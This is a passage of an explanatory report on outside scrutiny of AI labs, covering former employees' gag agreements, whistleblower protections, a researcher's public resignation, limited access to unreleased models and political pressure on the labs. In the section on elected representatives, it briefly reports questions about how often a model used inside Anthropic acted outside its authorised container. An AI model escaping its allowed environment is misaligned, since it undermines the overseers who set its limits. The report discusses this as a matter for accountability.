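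Campaigners had been asking for restraint for three years by then, but they probably deserve little credit for the change. The petition came in the same month as the Hugging Face breach, and its signatories could see for themselves how quickly the models were improving.

### What former employees were allowed to say

People who leave a lab can no longer see its newest systems. At OpenAI, they could also lose money for talking about what they had already seen. In May 2024, Vox reported, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. The exit papers put at risk shares that staff had already earned.

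Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and risked nearly $2 million in shares (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Sam Altman responded to the Vox report by saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then obtained documents that Altman and other executives had signed, which Gizmodo took as an indication that he did know. Executives sometimes sign papers without reading them closely, so the signatures show only that he had the opportunity to know.

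About a week after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested shares, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from those papers and released most former staff from it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Former staff remained bound if the company had also promised not to criticise them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

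On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while governments could not. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers the signatories feared were legal. They asked the companies to:

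- drop agreements that ban criticism about risks, and not punish critics through their shares
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff raise concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Eleven of the letter's signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, less than two weeks after the company promised not to take away people's shares. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name. OpenAI told Fox Business that it agreed with part of the letter (*OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'*).

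The legal gap has since narrowed but not closed. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would cover reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues prefer that standard because staff would not need to identify a broken law or predict a disaster. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

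Even a good law would not settle disputes about motive. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that staff who remain will notice. OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in October similarly disagree about motive.

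### Jacob Coxon's resignation

By September 2026 a departing researcher could at least criticise a lab publicly and reach a large audience. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race. He urged other researchers to demand different conditions. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026).

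Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. That makes it hard to dismiss the post as marketing. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too.

Coxon's accusation was about the companies' direction more than their conduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared pressure would make it cut corners later. Forlini complained that Coxon left readers frightened without telling them what to do. Confidentiality rules may have limited what he could reveal, and four months is also a short time to witness wrongdoing.

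Hubinger and Marks, both still at Anthropic, publicly supported much of what Coxon had written about the danger. Marks added that more senior employees were more worried. Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he feared future systems that help to build their successors.

Anthropic did not deny that its technology might be catastrophic. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, and said it supported a lawful way for the industry to coordinate the pace of new models. Seven months earlier, it had dropped the policy's original commitment to pause. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had commented when The Philadelphia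 Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) went to press.

The labs have done the most to restrict what former staff can say, through contracts and dismissals. Other insiders' success contributed only indirectly, by helping to build companies whose shares became too valuable to give up lightly. That success also gave former staff an audience, because reporters and politicians listen to people who have seen the systems from inside.

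### Who gets to see an unreleased model?

Academics and most governments cannot study a new model until the lab gives them access or releases it. The evidence about academics comes largely from researchers' own accounts, such as David Krueger's, but clearly few organisations have early access.

The US government's access is formally voluntary (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but its export controls on Anthropic's models in June gave companies a strong reason to agree to it. The British institute has no such power and lost some of its access that autumn. According to the British AI minister, governments outside those two countries have even less access.

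Elected representatives can be outsiders even in the country where the labs are based. On 10 August 2026 the US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic about the security incidents it had disclosed in July. In a published reply, he called the company's answer "insufficient" (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had not released its logs or fully answered most of his questions, including how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. Anthropic published more about its models' unintended actions in October. British MPs met a similar refusal when they asked for the missing parts of METR's report.

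The public can also learn of new rules after the companies do. In July the White House reportedly sent the labs a draft of its voluntary safety standards for comment, and no public version had appeared by the end of the month, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Officials had good reason to ask the labs whether the tests would work, but academics and civil society groups might have noticed different faults, such as a harm the draft had missed.

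Labs closed their models because of commercial interests and cost before safety researchers had much influence, but safety work has since given them another reason for secrecy. When testers show that a model can break into computer networks, the lab has a respectable argument for giving it to 40 organisations instead of everyone. Even if that argument is correct, as it probably was for Mythos, independent academics can't check it. Embedded evaluators could widen the gap in access, because a few trusted organisations would see almost everything while others saw no more than before.

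### Is the safety field insular?

Safety researchers may also keep people out through their own habits, a charge Transformer made in its article on the field's insularity. The article argued that researchers escaped academia's burdens by building a separate intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

Readers who replied to the article thought it was out of date. They pointed out that most participants in the MATS training programme publish at major conferences and that BlueDot Impact advertises its AI safety courses on LinkedIn. One wrote that the British institute had offered £15 million in research grants and could fund only half the projects it wanted to. Another doubted that universities would do better in a fair comparison. But a reader who runs a safety programme agreed with the charge and said the community has a start-up mindset and spends too little time checking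 its assumptions.

Many of these readers were defending their own field, and most of their examples concern recruitment. A field can recruit widely while its newcomers still learn to ask the same questions. On whether safety researchers ignore those in neighbouring fields, a narrower question, the figures from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that both fields are insular, but safety slightly less so.

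Another reader thought insularity had made the field bad at talking to the public. This reader wrote that safety researchers discuss extinction in 2100 and not the teenager who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. But the response to Coxon suggests that extinction can hold the public's attention, at least when the warning comes from someone who has just left a lab.

### Influence without access

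Outsiders have sometimes gotten a lab to change faster than its own staff could. The best-documented case is OpenAI's retreat on exit agreements. Employees were already uneasy about the terms when a reporter published them, and the company gave up a legal advantage within about a week. Press coverage worked because the problem was easy to explain and fix, which is seldom true of a flaw in how a company trains its models.

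Press coverage of Coxon's resignation also reached politicians. The day after Coxon's post, the British politician Darren Jones wrote to Andy Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD, calling for an international treaty on superintelligence. Jones wrote that some people feared the end of humanity and others suspected hype before the companies sold shares to the public, but that governments should step in either way.

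In the US, outsiders gained a different kind of influence in the November 2026 elections, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The same month, House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus of more than two dozen. Incoming committee leaders planned to investigate AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and, unlike Casar acting alone, will be able to issue subpoenas.

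Outside groups may already have changed a bill. In June, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed to block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Civil society groups, safety advocates and labour groups rarely cite one another's papers, but they all opposed this clause. By November Trahan was reworking a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The election and the summer's accidents also strengthened the case for state laws, so the change can't be credited to the objectors alone.

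The exit poll does not show that voters share the safety researchers' priorities. It grouped AI with data centres, and The Philadelphia Inquirer traces much of the public backlash to electricity bills, lost jobs and the strain on local resources. Those concerns are closer to Marsh's complaints after Bletchley than to the fear of losing control of AI.
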